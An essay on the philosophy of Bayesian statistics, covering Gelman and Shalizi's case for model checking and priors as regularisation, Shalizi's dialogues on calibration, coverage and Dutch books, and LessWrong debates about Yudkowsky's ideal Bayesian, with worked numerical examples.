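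Gelman and Shalizi answer that scientists often know a theory has serious problems before they have an alternative. By 1900 physicists had found enough anomalies, such as the orbit of Mercury, to see that Newtonian physics had to change, though relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist. Bayesian practitioners had also long accepted this point. Gelman, Meng and Stern wrote in 1996 that any meaningful Bayesian analysis should at least check whether the model gives a reasonable summary of the data.

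### The probabilities of models

Gelman and Shalizi also distrust the probabilities that Bayesians calculate for whole models. Suppose 100 measurements with a known standard deviation of 1 have an average of 0.2, and we compare two models. In the first, the true mean is exactly zero, while in the second it can take any value and has a normal prior centred on zero. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the first model divided by their probability under the second, and it depends heavily on the width of that prior.

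| Standard deviation of the prior | Bayes factor in favour of zero | Probability of zero, starting from even odds | Estimated mean if it isn't zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 58% | 0.198 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 93% | 0.200 |
| 100 | 135 | 99.3% | 0.200 |

The estimate hardly changes, because 100 measurements outweigh any of these priors. But a wider prior assigns more probability to means like 50 or −120, which leaves less for means near 0.2.

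Yudkowsky could say that the low score is deserved, because the theory spreads its probability over everything. That is right if someone really expected means of 50 or −120. But an analyst usually picks a very wide prior so that it has little influence on the estimate, and doesn't care whether its standard deviation is 10 or 100. The choice between 10 and 100 then decides which model wins, even though it makes no difference to the estimate.

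Gelman and Shalizi don't think classical significance tests are the answer. In this example the p-value is 0.046, and many researchers would reject a mean of zero. Yet even the most favourable alternative, a mean of exactly 0.2, makes the data only 7.4 times as probable as a mean of zero does.

Gelman and Shalizi would rather build a larger model that contains both competing models. For example, political scientists have asked whether voters prefer the party closest to their own views or a more extreme party on their side. Gelman suggested modeling voters as doing some of each and estimating how much. He and Shalizi accept that model probabilities can still help with prediction, as long as people don't take them too seriously.

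### Priors as regularisation

The voting study needed Bayesian methods because some states had few respondents. A prior based on similar groups pulls noisy estimates strongly towards those groups' average but has little effect on precise ones. Suppose a poll puts Republican support in some group at 70%, with a standard error of 10 points, while similar groups elsewhere average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Using the other groups as a prior gives an estimate of 54%. If the poll's standard error were only 2 points, the estimate would be 67%.

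For Gelman and Shalizi, this is what a prior is for. They argue that it cannot represent the analyst's beliefs, because it gives the model as a whole a probability of 1 and she thinks the model is false. They see it as a form of regularisation, like the penalties that frequentists use. Ridge regression, for example, chooses the coefficients β that minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared coefficients.

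The result is exactly the most probable β under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance σ²/λ, where σ² is the noise variance. In *Bayes < Darwin-Wallace* Shalizi says the important question about any such device is whether its influence fades at the right rate as data accumulate.

Some LessWrong readers draw the opposite conclusion. If a penalty amounts to a prior, then everyone who uses one is doing Bayesian inference, and two frequentists with different penalties are just as subjective as two Bayesians with different priors. They are right about the subjectivity. But in ridge regression the penalized estimate matches only the most probable value in the posterior, whereas a Bayesian uses the whole posterior. Frequentists also often set λ by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out data, so λ need not reflect what they believed beforehand.

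Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013) raise a different objection in their commentary, *The humble Bayesian*. They agree that Bayesians should check their models, but they want to keep the probabilities of hypotheses at the centre of inference. They argue that if the prior is only a device, it is unclear what the posterior means, or why anyone should care that data simulated from it look wrong. Gelman and Shalizi (2013) grant in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’* that the less seriously one takes a prior as a probability, the less one learns when the model fails. They might have granted less, since an engineer can assume that a beam is perfectly rigid, work out what follows, and learn from the error without ever having believed the assumption.

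### Whether Bayesian inference is induction

Gelman and Shalizi question whether Bayesian updating is any more inductive than other methods, though philosophers often present it as the logic of induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. If induction just means going from particular observations to general claims, then frequentist statistics is inductive too, and so is picking a model at random, keeping it until its errors pile up, and picking another. If induction means reaching the truth in the long run, which is called consistency, then updating is neither sufficient nor necessary for it.

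A Bayesian might say that updating is special because it follows from axioms of rational belief. Updating is then a deduction, since the axioms, the prior and the data together entail the posterior. But one can write axioms for many other ways of learning, and choosing between them requires knowing which ones lead to the truth.

Gelman and Shalizi argue that particular facts justify generalisation. They borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton. A chemist needs very few samples to establish the melting point of bismuth, because samples of a pure element have the same physical properties. Similarly, a pollster can generalise from 1,000 people to a country if she picked them at random. Statisticians state such facts as assumptions in their models, and the rest is deduction. Some guarantees hold for any data, such as the limit on how many bits Solomonoff's average can fall behind one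 of its hypotheses. But these guarantees concern scores on data already seen, and even the best hypothesis so far may predict new data badly.

Mayo (2012), in *The Error Statistical Philosophy and The Practice of Bayesian Statistics*, welcomes the paper's use of her ideas but denies that model checking is purely deductive. A low probability does not refute a model, because any exact sequence of 100 coin flips is very improbable. Calling a misfit genuine means inferring, inductively, that it would happen again. A prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, so one of those may be wrong instead. If the measuring instrument in the finger puzzle added noise with a variance of 1, the check would fail in the same way, even though the agent was right about what the instrument was measuring.

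Gelman and Shalizi concede that they oversimplified. They also admit they have no rule for deciding when a discrepancy is large enough to matter, and they still struggle with this in their applied work.

### Whether the check is itself Bayesian

The psychologist John Kruschke accepts that analysts must check their models, but in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* (2013) he denies that they have to leave Bayesian inference to do so. He fits a straight line with normal noise to fifty data points that visibly curve upwards. His test statistic T is how far the two end points lie above the line, minus the same quantity for the two middle points. The p-value is 0.116, so the check does not reject the line. He then fits a larger model that adds a squared term and allows for outliers. The coefficient of the squared term almost certainly lies between 0.20 and 0.26, so the trend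 is curved.

Kruschke's other example shows the opposite error, a low p-value for a true model. He generated the data from the larger model, but he still finds an apparent twist in the outliers, invents a test statistic T to measure it, and gets a p-value of 0.032. He concludes that analysts should skip the p-value, add the pattern they think they see to the model, and estimate it.

This is good advice, and close to what Gelman did with the voting data, but the examples are less damaging to checks in general. The T that missed the curve used only four of the fifty points. The T that found a twist came from a deliberate search for something wrong, and the p-value doesn't account for that search. Twenty independent checks on a correct model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

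Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge, in response to Senn (2013), *Comment on Gelman and Shalizi*, that the same complaint applies to them. They choose a model because it fits the data, so the error rates they calculate for the final model are not those of the whole procedure. They do not know how much this matters. They also agree with Senn that other forms of regularisation could have produced similar results in the voting study.

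Kruschke's plan still needs someone to notice the curve. He suggests that this step may be Bayesian too, because some psychologists explain perception as updating over a large mental library of patterns. For example, people see a shaded disc as a bump or a dent depending on which edge is lighter, apparently because they assume that light comes from above. But a mental library may also lack the right pattern, and Kruschke does not claim that the theory is true. He warns that many algorithms are "approximately" Bayesian without being necessarily related to Bayesian computation, which is also a problem for Yudkowsky's claim about successful minds.

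A reader of Gelman's blog made a similar argument without appealing to psychology. He wrote that rejecting a model means judging that a much better one must be easy to find, so a model check is a quick approximation to updating over a longer list of models. Gelman answered "Fair enough", but said he does not assign probabilities to hypotheses when he checks a model, and that the paper was meant to describe what he does.

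In the rejoinder, Gelman and Shalizi imagine programming the whole process into an artificial intelligence. Estimation would be no problem, and the program could perhaps enlarge its models by combining parts from a fixed stock. They cannot see how it would compare real data with simulated data unless it contained a "homunculus", a little person to look at the graphs. They think Kruschke may be right that the program could make this comparison by Bayesian means.

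A program with a fixed list of features to compare is easy to write, and it would catch the wrong variance in the finger puzzle if variance were on the list. A machine that could detect something unexpected in a graph would solve the practical problem, but whether it was Bayesian would depend on how it detected it.

In their commentary, *How to practise Bayesian statistics outside the Bayesian church* (2013), Borsboom and Haig ask for an account, missing from both sides, of how scientists construct models. Gelman and Shalizi agree that they do not have one.

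LessWrong members discussed the preprint in the summer of 2010. A statistics student argued that model checks are compatible with perfect Bayesianism because nobody's real prior is exactly a normal distribution or any other textbook formula. The prior in the software is only a model of what the analyst believes, and she should test it like any other model. Another member replied that a perfect Bayesian chooses a prior once and then only updates it, with no step for throwing the model away. *Non-Bayesianism for Bayesians* extends this strict definition by counting all research into which priors work well as non-Bayesian, including that of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom many rationalists admire. Gelman and Shalizi name Jaynes as a direct influence because he showed how much one can learn when a model fails.

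The student's defence fits the redistricting study. Gelman and King, if asked beforehand, would probably have said that the two lines might have different slopes, so the parallel lines did not represent their beliefs. The defence is less convincing when nobody has thought of the alternative. By Bayes's theorem, scientists who now give a new theory some probability must always have given it some, even before they had heard of it, which Gelman and Shalizi call "a truly remarkable form of Platonism".

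The defence also assumes that the analyst has a definite prior for the software to approximate. In Bayesian theory, she could discover it by offering herself a series of carefully designed bets. Shalizi writes in *Praxis and Ideology in Bayesian Data Analysis* that no honest and self-aware analyst will claim to have done this. If asked where her prior came from, such an analyst will mention tradition, mathematical convenience, what the computer can handle, and some mixture of scientific knowledge and guesswork.

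## Arguments about degrees of belief, and the rationalist replies

Even if the analyst could discover her true prior by offering herself bets, Shalizi would still ask what anyone could learn about the world from the resulting probabilities. He discusses this in two dialogues on his blog, in which Q presses A, a statistician who holds Shalizi's views.

### One exact probability for every event

*On the Certainty of the Bayesian Fortune-Teller* (2009) starts from a book by Riccardo Rebonato, a specialist in financial risk. Rebonato mocks the false precision of banks that used five years of data to calculate, to four significant figures, the annual loss they had only a 0.5% chance of exceeding. (Shalizi calls this a once-in-two-thousand-years loss, but 0.5% a year means once in two hundred years.) Rebonato favours Bayesian methods because they give a distribution for an unknown quantity instead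 of one number.

Shalizi agrees with the warning but thinks a Bayesian agent can't heed it. The agent is unsure which hypothesis is true, but it acts on its predictive distribution, which averages over the hypotheses and gives every observable event a single exact probability. Given enough time, the agent will state the bank's loss to any number of digits.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 20% or 80%, and an agent thinks these equally likely. The agent gives heads on the next toss a probability of 50%, as it would for a coin it knew to be fair, but its probabilities for longer runs differ. It gives two heads in a row a probability of (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34, against 0.25 for the fair coin, because the first head makes a second more likely. It puts the probability of more than 65 heads in 100 tosses at about 50%, against 0.1% for the fair coin. A bank that was uncertain in this way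 about the default rate on its loans would hold far more capital than one that assumed it knew the rate. The agent also has a reason to collect data. If it can watch one toss before betting on the next, it expects to win 68% of the time, while watching a coin it knew to be fair would not improve its chances.

So the agent's uncertainty remains after the averaging, as dependence between events, as Shalizi acknowledges. He objects that the agent treats the averaged process "as certainly correct". The agent can't be more cautious about one toss of the unknown coin than about one toss of the fair coin, and if its even weighting of the two hypotheses is only a guess, the 50% probability doesn't reflect that.

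The economist Robert Waldmann suggests a repair in *Uncertainty for a Recovering Bayesian Fortune Teller*. His agent sets aside 10% of its probability for possibilities it has never imagined and updates only within the other 90%. Nobody can say what would happen in an unimagined world, so the chance of heads becomes a range, from 45% to 55%. But Waldmann admits that the share he would set aside himself is closer to 90% than 10%, and he considers what this would mean if he were leaving the 50th floor by either the door or the window. With 10% set aside, his chance of surviving is at least 90% by the door and at most 10% by the window. With 90% set aside, the ranges are roughly 10–100% and 0–90%, which overlap too much to show that the door is safer. He concludes that everyday life requires more confidence than people can justify.

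### Coverage

Shalizi turned from forecasts to estimates in *On the Uncertainty of the Bayesian Estimator* (2016). A 95% credible interval is a range with a posterior probability of 95%. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure with 95% coverage, meaning its intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated draws of the data, whatever that value is.

Suppose an analyst's prior for some quantity is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and she measures it once, with a normal error of variance 1. If the measurement is x, her posterior is normal with mean x/2 and variance 1/2, so her 95% credible interval is x/2 ± 1.39.

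| True value | How often the interval contains it | Prior probability of a value at least this far from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | 96% | 32% |
| 2 | 78% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 41% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 11% | 0.006% |

The interval contains the true value 95% of the time only on average over the prior. Q imagines a goddess who draws a new true value from the prior every morning, which would make that average meaningful. Usually, though, there is one fixed value, and nobody drew it from the analyst's prior. The confidence interval x ± 1.96 has 95% coverage in every row, but it is 41% longer and still requires the right model of the measurement error. Shalizi had written in the first dialogue that coverage, unlike coherence, "connects you to reality."

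A Bayesian can answer that her prior gave a value as extreme as 4 only a 1-in-16,000 chance, so failing there barely affects her average performance. This is a good answer if the prior summarises real experience, but not if she chose it for convenience. A model check would at least warn her, because under her model a measurement as extreme as 4 occurs only about once in 200 times.

More data also help. After 100 measurements, the coverage at a true value of 4 is 93%. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees this kind of improvement for well-behaved models with a fixed number of parameters, but it fails when the number of parameters grows with the data. Shalizi gives the example of brain imaging, where researchers estimate the responses of tens of thousands of small regions at once. He doubts they would be happy if their 99% intervals were right for only 1% of the regions.

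Large numbers can help the Bayesian here as well. Suppose the true responses have a variance of 16, but the analyst assumes 1. Her 95% intervals will contain only about half of them. But her measurements will have a variance of 17 where her model predicts 2, so if she estimated the prior's variance from the data instead of fixing it, her average coverage would be about 95%.

Coverage isn't sufficient either. Q proposes flipping a coin with a 95% chance of heads for each possible value of the parameter, and including the value in the set if the coin lands heads. The set ignores the data but still contains the true value 95% of the time. Shalizi replies that a good set must also be consistent.

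### Certainty of being calibrated

Q also objects that a Bayesian agent is calibrated with probability 1. The statistician Philip Dawid proved this in 1982, but that probability is the agent's own, as in Doob's theorem. *On Individual Risk* (2014) uses this certainty as a test: if the forecasts turn out not to be calibrated, this discredits the agent's whole distribution, because the agent gave that outcome probability 0.

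In *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, Belot (2013) considers someone who forecasts the chance of snow every day forever. To count as calibrated, she only has to be right on average over the days when she says 50% or more, and over the days when she says less. She fails if it snows exactly when her forecast is below 50%. Belot then imagines two players who take turns extending the record of snowy and snowless days. Whatever the first player does, the second can prevent her from being calibrated by following this pattern for long enough on every turn. Topologists call a set of records "meagre", or negligibly small, if the second player can always keep the resulting record out of it. The records on which she is calibrated form a meagre set, yet if she is a Bayesian she has to give that set a probability of 1.

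The theorem applies to every forecasting method, so it gives no advantage to frequentists. It also uses a strange sense of "typical", in which a typical sequence of coin tosses does not settle at 50% heads, even though a fair coin's tosses do. Belot sees no special problem for practical Bayesian statisticians, only for those who say rationality requires this certainty. Shalizi grants that our world may be atypical, but he thinks the Bayesian then relies on a "pre-established harmony" between the world and her prior.

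In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando (2024) works out when a similar conflict arises for learning. An agent who rules out no finite sequence of data will learn a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, on every possible sequence, so the objection does not apply to ordinary measurement. But the agent can fail on questions that no finite record can settle, such as whether it will one day stop snowing for good. If, after any record, further data could still sway the agent either way on this question, the agent will typically fail to learn the answer. Zaffora Blando proves that every sufficiently complex class of problems contains some for which failure is typical.

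### Dutch books

Coherence here means having beliefs that obey the laws of probability and updating them by Bayes's theorem. The best-known argument for it is based on the Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together guarantee a loss.

An agent is betting on two tosses of the coin with a 20% or 80% chance of heads, and will still give the second toss a 50% chance of heads if the first lands heads. Before the first toss, a bookmaker sells the agent a ticket for 68 cents. It pays $1 if both tosses land heads, and the agent gets the 68 cents back if the first lands tails. The agent thinks this is fair. If the first toss lands heads, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 50 cents, which the agent now thinks is fair, and the agent is down 18 cents. The bookmaker also has the agent bet 9 cents at even odds that the first toss will land heads. With both bets, the agent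 loses 9 cents whichever way that toss lands.

Shalizi doesn't dispute the arithmetic of the Dutch book argument. When Q asks whether to worry about a Dutch book, A can't see why. In the 2016 dialogue A adds that he doesn't care at what odds somebody might bet, and finds it revealing that a supposedly universal requirement of rationality has to be expressed in terms of money and bookmakers. This objection is too quick, because the bookmaker only illustrates the fact that the agent's choices, taken together, leave it worse off in every case than doing nothing.

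But coherence doesn't protect an agent from ordinary losses. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on days when it rains half the time. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and she will lose 10 cents a day on average. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) makes the general point that an uncalibrated forecaster will find some losing bets attractive. So anyone who wants to avoid losses has a reason to care about calibration.

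### The backwards arrow of time

Shalizi had himself relied on Dutch book arguments in *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic*, to support his claim that anyone who uses probabilities as degrees of belief must update them by conditioning. The paper argues against Jaynes's view that the entropy of a physical system is an observer's uncertainty about the exact state of its particles.

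The argument assumes that the laws of motion are reversible, that the observer updates by Bayes's theorem, and that entropy is the observer's uncertainty. Suppose a system could be in any of eight equally likely states, so the observer lacks three bits of information. Reversible motion takes each state to a different state, so there are still eight possibilities and three bits of uncertainty. If a measurement then rules out half of the possibilities, two bits remain. Measurements reduce uncertainty on average, so entropy falls over time, but under the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of a closed system never falls.

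Jaynes avoided this result by recalculating the distribution from the latest measurement alone. Shalizi objects that no statistical principle justifies throwing away the earlier measurements. He would rather give up the third assumption and define entropy by the number of microscopic states compatible with the system's present large-scale condition. He points out that one can do this and still treat probabilities as degrees of belief, so the paper refutes a theory of entropy but not Bayesianism in general.

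On LessWrong, one commenter called the paper flat-out wrong, and another objected that a system under observation isn't closed. The observer's brain and instruments do physical work, which can produce at least as much entropy as the measurement removes. This reply preserves the second law for the system and observer together, but it doesn't explain why entropy rises when milk mixes into coffee that nobody is watching, since under reversible motion the observer's uncertainty about the exact state stays the same.

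### Laws and tools

Yudkowsky's general defence is that critics mistake a law for a tool. In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* he compares good reasoning to getting out of a maze. The maze has a shortest path even if nobody inside can find it. A walker may do best by keeping one hand on the wall, but it still makes sense to ask how much longer that route is, and the answer may inspire a better method. Similarly, no heat engine can be more efficient than the ideal Carnot engine, which nobody can build. Yudkowsky regards Bayesian updating as a limit of this kind, because no other way of updating has a higher expected score.

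This answers the complaint that updating is often impractical, and it explains why the success of other tools doesn't refute the law. It is also consistent with the fact that imitating the ideal can backfire. For example, someone who is following the wall of a maze and leaves it for a single turn, because that turn is on the shortest path, may end up going in circles.

The weakness of this argument is that the "expected" score is calculated from the agent's own prior. After one head, the agent with the 20%-or-80% coin forecasts 68%. Under its prior, this forecast has an average logarithmic loss of 0.90 bits, against 1 bit for a forecast of 50%. If the coin is fair, the 68% forecast has an average loss of 1.10 bits. Unlike the limit on a Carnot engine, which holds whatever the engineer believes, the optimality of the update depends on the agent's prior.

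A LessWrong post, *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, takes up the same analogy. It argues that if Bayes is the Carnot engine, no other method should beat it at anything we want from a reasoner, yet some frequentist methods guarantee calibration with limited data and a subjective prior does not. Its main example is conformal inference. If a forecaster has 99 past errors and the next case is of the same kind, the next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the errors are ordered by size. An interval that extends from the forecast by the 95th smallest past error in each direction will therefore contain the truth at least 95% of the time. A commenter replied that bad calibration comes from picking an arbitrary prior, which is a misuse of Bayesian methods. The post's author answered that nothing in the subjective theory prevents a prior from being far from the truth.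 Conformal inference also makes an assumption, that the next case resembles the past ones, but people can often check this or arrange for it.

### A case where Bayes fails

In a comment on the LessWrong post *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Yudkowsky said that to change his mind he would want to see a case in which Bayesian rules give the wrong answer even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge. He also wanted refutations of the main theorems in favour of coherence, and a rival theory that survives the same scrutiny.

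He thinks frequentism fails this test because p-values depend on the experimenter's intentions. Suppose someone flips a coin 12 times and gets 3 tails. If she had planned 12 flips, the p-value for a bias towards heads is 0.073. If she had planned to stop at the third tail, it is 0.033. The flips are the same, and neither a faster computer nor better background knowledge removes the difference between the p-values. A Bayesian gets the same posterior either way. Frequentists reply that the two plans are different procedures with different error rates, and that someone free to stop whenever the results look good can mislead people.

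None of Shalizi's examples meets Yudkowsky's demand. The agents in the finger puzzles gave the truth zero probability, so their prior knowledge was not well calibrated. For some true values, the interval contains the truth only 11% of the time, but those values would be very rare if the prior were well calibrated. Belot's contrary weather has zero probability under the forecaster's prior, so it won't happen if that prior is right.

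But the demand is nearly impossible to meet, which limits what Yudkowsky can infer from the failure to meet it. If the prior matches how often each hypothesis is true in cases like this one, updating is a calculation with frequencies that frequentists accept, like the one for the medical test. The dispute is about what to do when nobody knows whether the prior is any good, a problem that Shalizi thinks is the most important one and that Yudkowsky assumes away.

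The theorems Yudkowsky cites don't fill the gap. One of them, the complete class theorem, shows that under certain conditions a decision rule is Bayesian for some prior, or close to it, if no other rule does better in every case. This includes estimating a coin's chance of heads as 70% whatever the data, because no rule does better when the true chance is 70%.

### Critics in and near the community

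The blogger nostalgebraist, from whom Ngo took the terms "weak" and "strong" Bayesianism, argued in 2017 that people cannot state most real problems in the form Bayes's theorem requires. To apply the theorem, an agent must already have a full list of hypotheses and know how they are logically related.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 98% chance that California will be a US state in 2100 and a 98% chance that the United States will exist then. She then notices that the first claim implies the second. A LessWrong commenter suggested treating the two claims as independent at first, then deleting the impossible combination and rescaling, which gives 97.96% and 99.96%. Nostalgebraist tried this on longer chains, in which each claim implies the next and each starts at 70%. The last claim rises to 95% in a chain of three and to 99.988% in a chain of ten, although nobody has learned anything about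 the world. A Bayesian can reply that independence was a bad starting point. But a person who hasn't yet noticed the connections doesn't have a better one, and looking for one takes time and effort that the Bayesian ideal leaves out.

*Against strong bayesianism* makes the related argument that an ideal Bayesian who simulates every possible universe may be a poor guide to thinking. Ngo compares it to a gigantic lookup table containing the best response to every situation for a million years. Studying the table would teach us little about thinking, because it doesn't think. He also imagines a literal-minded student who tries to become more Bayesian by calculating her beliefs to many decimal places, taking every evil demon seriously, and not bothering to make predictions in advance, since an ideal Bayesian gains nothing by it. Her teacher tells her to stop each time. Frequentists can equally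 follow the advice Ngo does endorse, such as starting from base rates and changing one's mind often.

Defenders answered that a book on optics won't improve anyone's eyesight but can help people work out how their vision is distorted. This analogy fits some Bayesian advice. For example, someone who expects to be more confident next month has made a mistake, because a Bayesian's present probability already equals the average of the probabilities she expects to have later.

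Some psychologists go further and claim that human learning is approximately Bayesian. In *I was of three minds, / Like a tree* (2011), Shalizi discusses a problem with their evidence that the philosophers Frederick Eberhardt and David Danks had pointed out. In the experiments, if the posterior for one answer is 70%, about 70% of the participants choose it. But Bayesians with the same information and the same rewards would all choose it, and they would be right 70% of the time, compared with 58% for the participants.

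### Scoring forecasts

Ngo does accept that people should judge degrees of belief with a scoring rule that rewards honesty, like Yudkowsky's, and this is where Shalizi and the rationalists have the most in common. In the 2016 dialogue, A wants "some reason to think that your posterior probabilities have some contact with reality". Forecasting sites such as Metaculus can supply one, because they ask for probabilities on questions with a clear answer and a closing date. Someone who says 70% on 100 unrelated questions should be right on roughly 61 to 79 of them, however they arrived at that number.

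Such a test is slow for rare events. A bank has a 98% chance of going five years without a huge loss if the annual risk is 0.5%, and still a 77% chance if the risk is 5%, so Rebonato's banks could hardly have used their own records to tell the two risks apart. Forecasts of events decades away are scored too late to help, and many questions are never scored because nobody has said what would count as an answer.

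A one-off event can count towards a forecaster's record, but a good record on elections and prices supports her forecast of something unprecedented only if the same skills apply. Ngo recalls a post whose author calculated that the probability of human extinction from AI was below 1 in 10^200. A forecaster could predict every election correctly for a century, and that record could still be no reason to believe her if she gave such a number.
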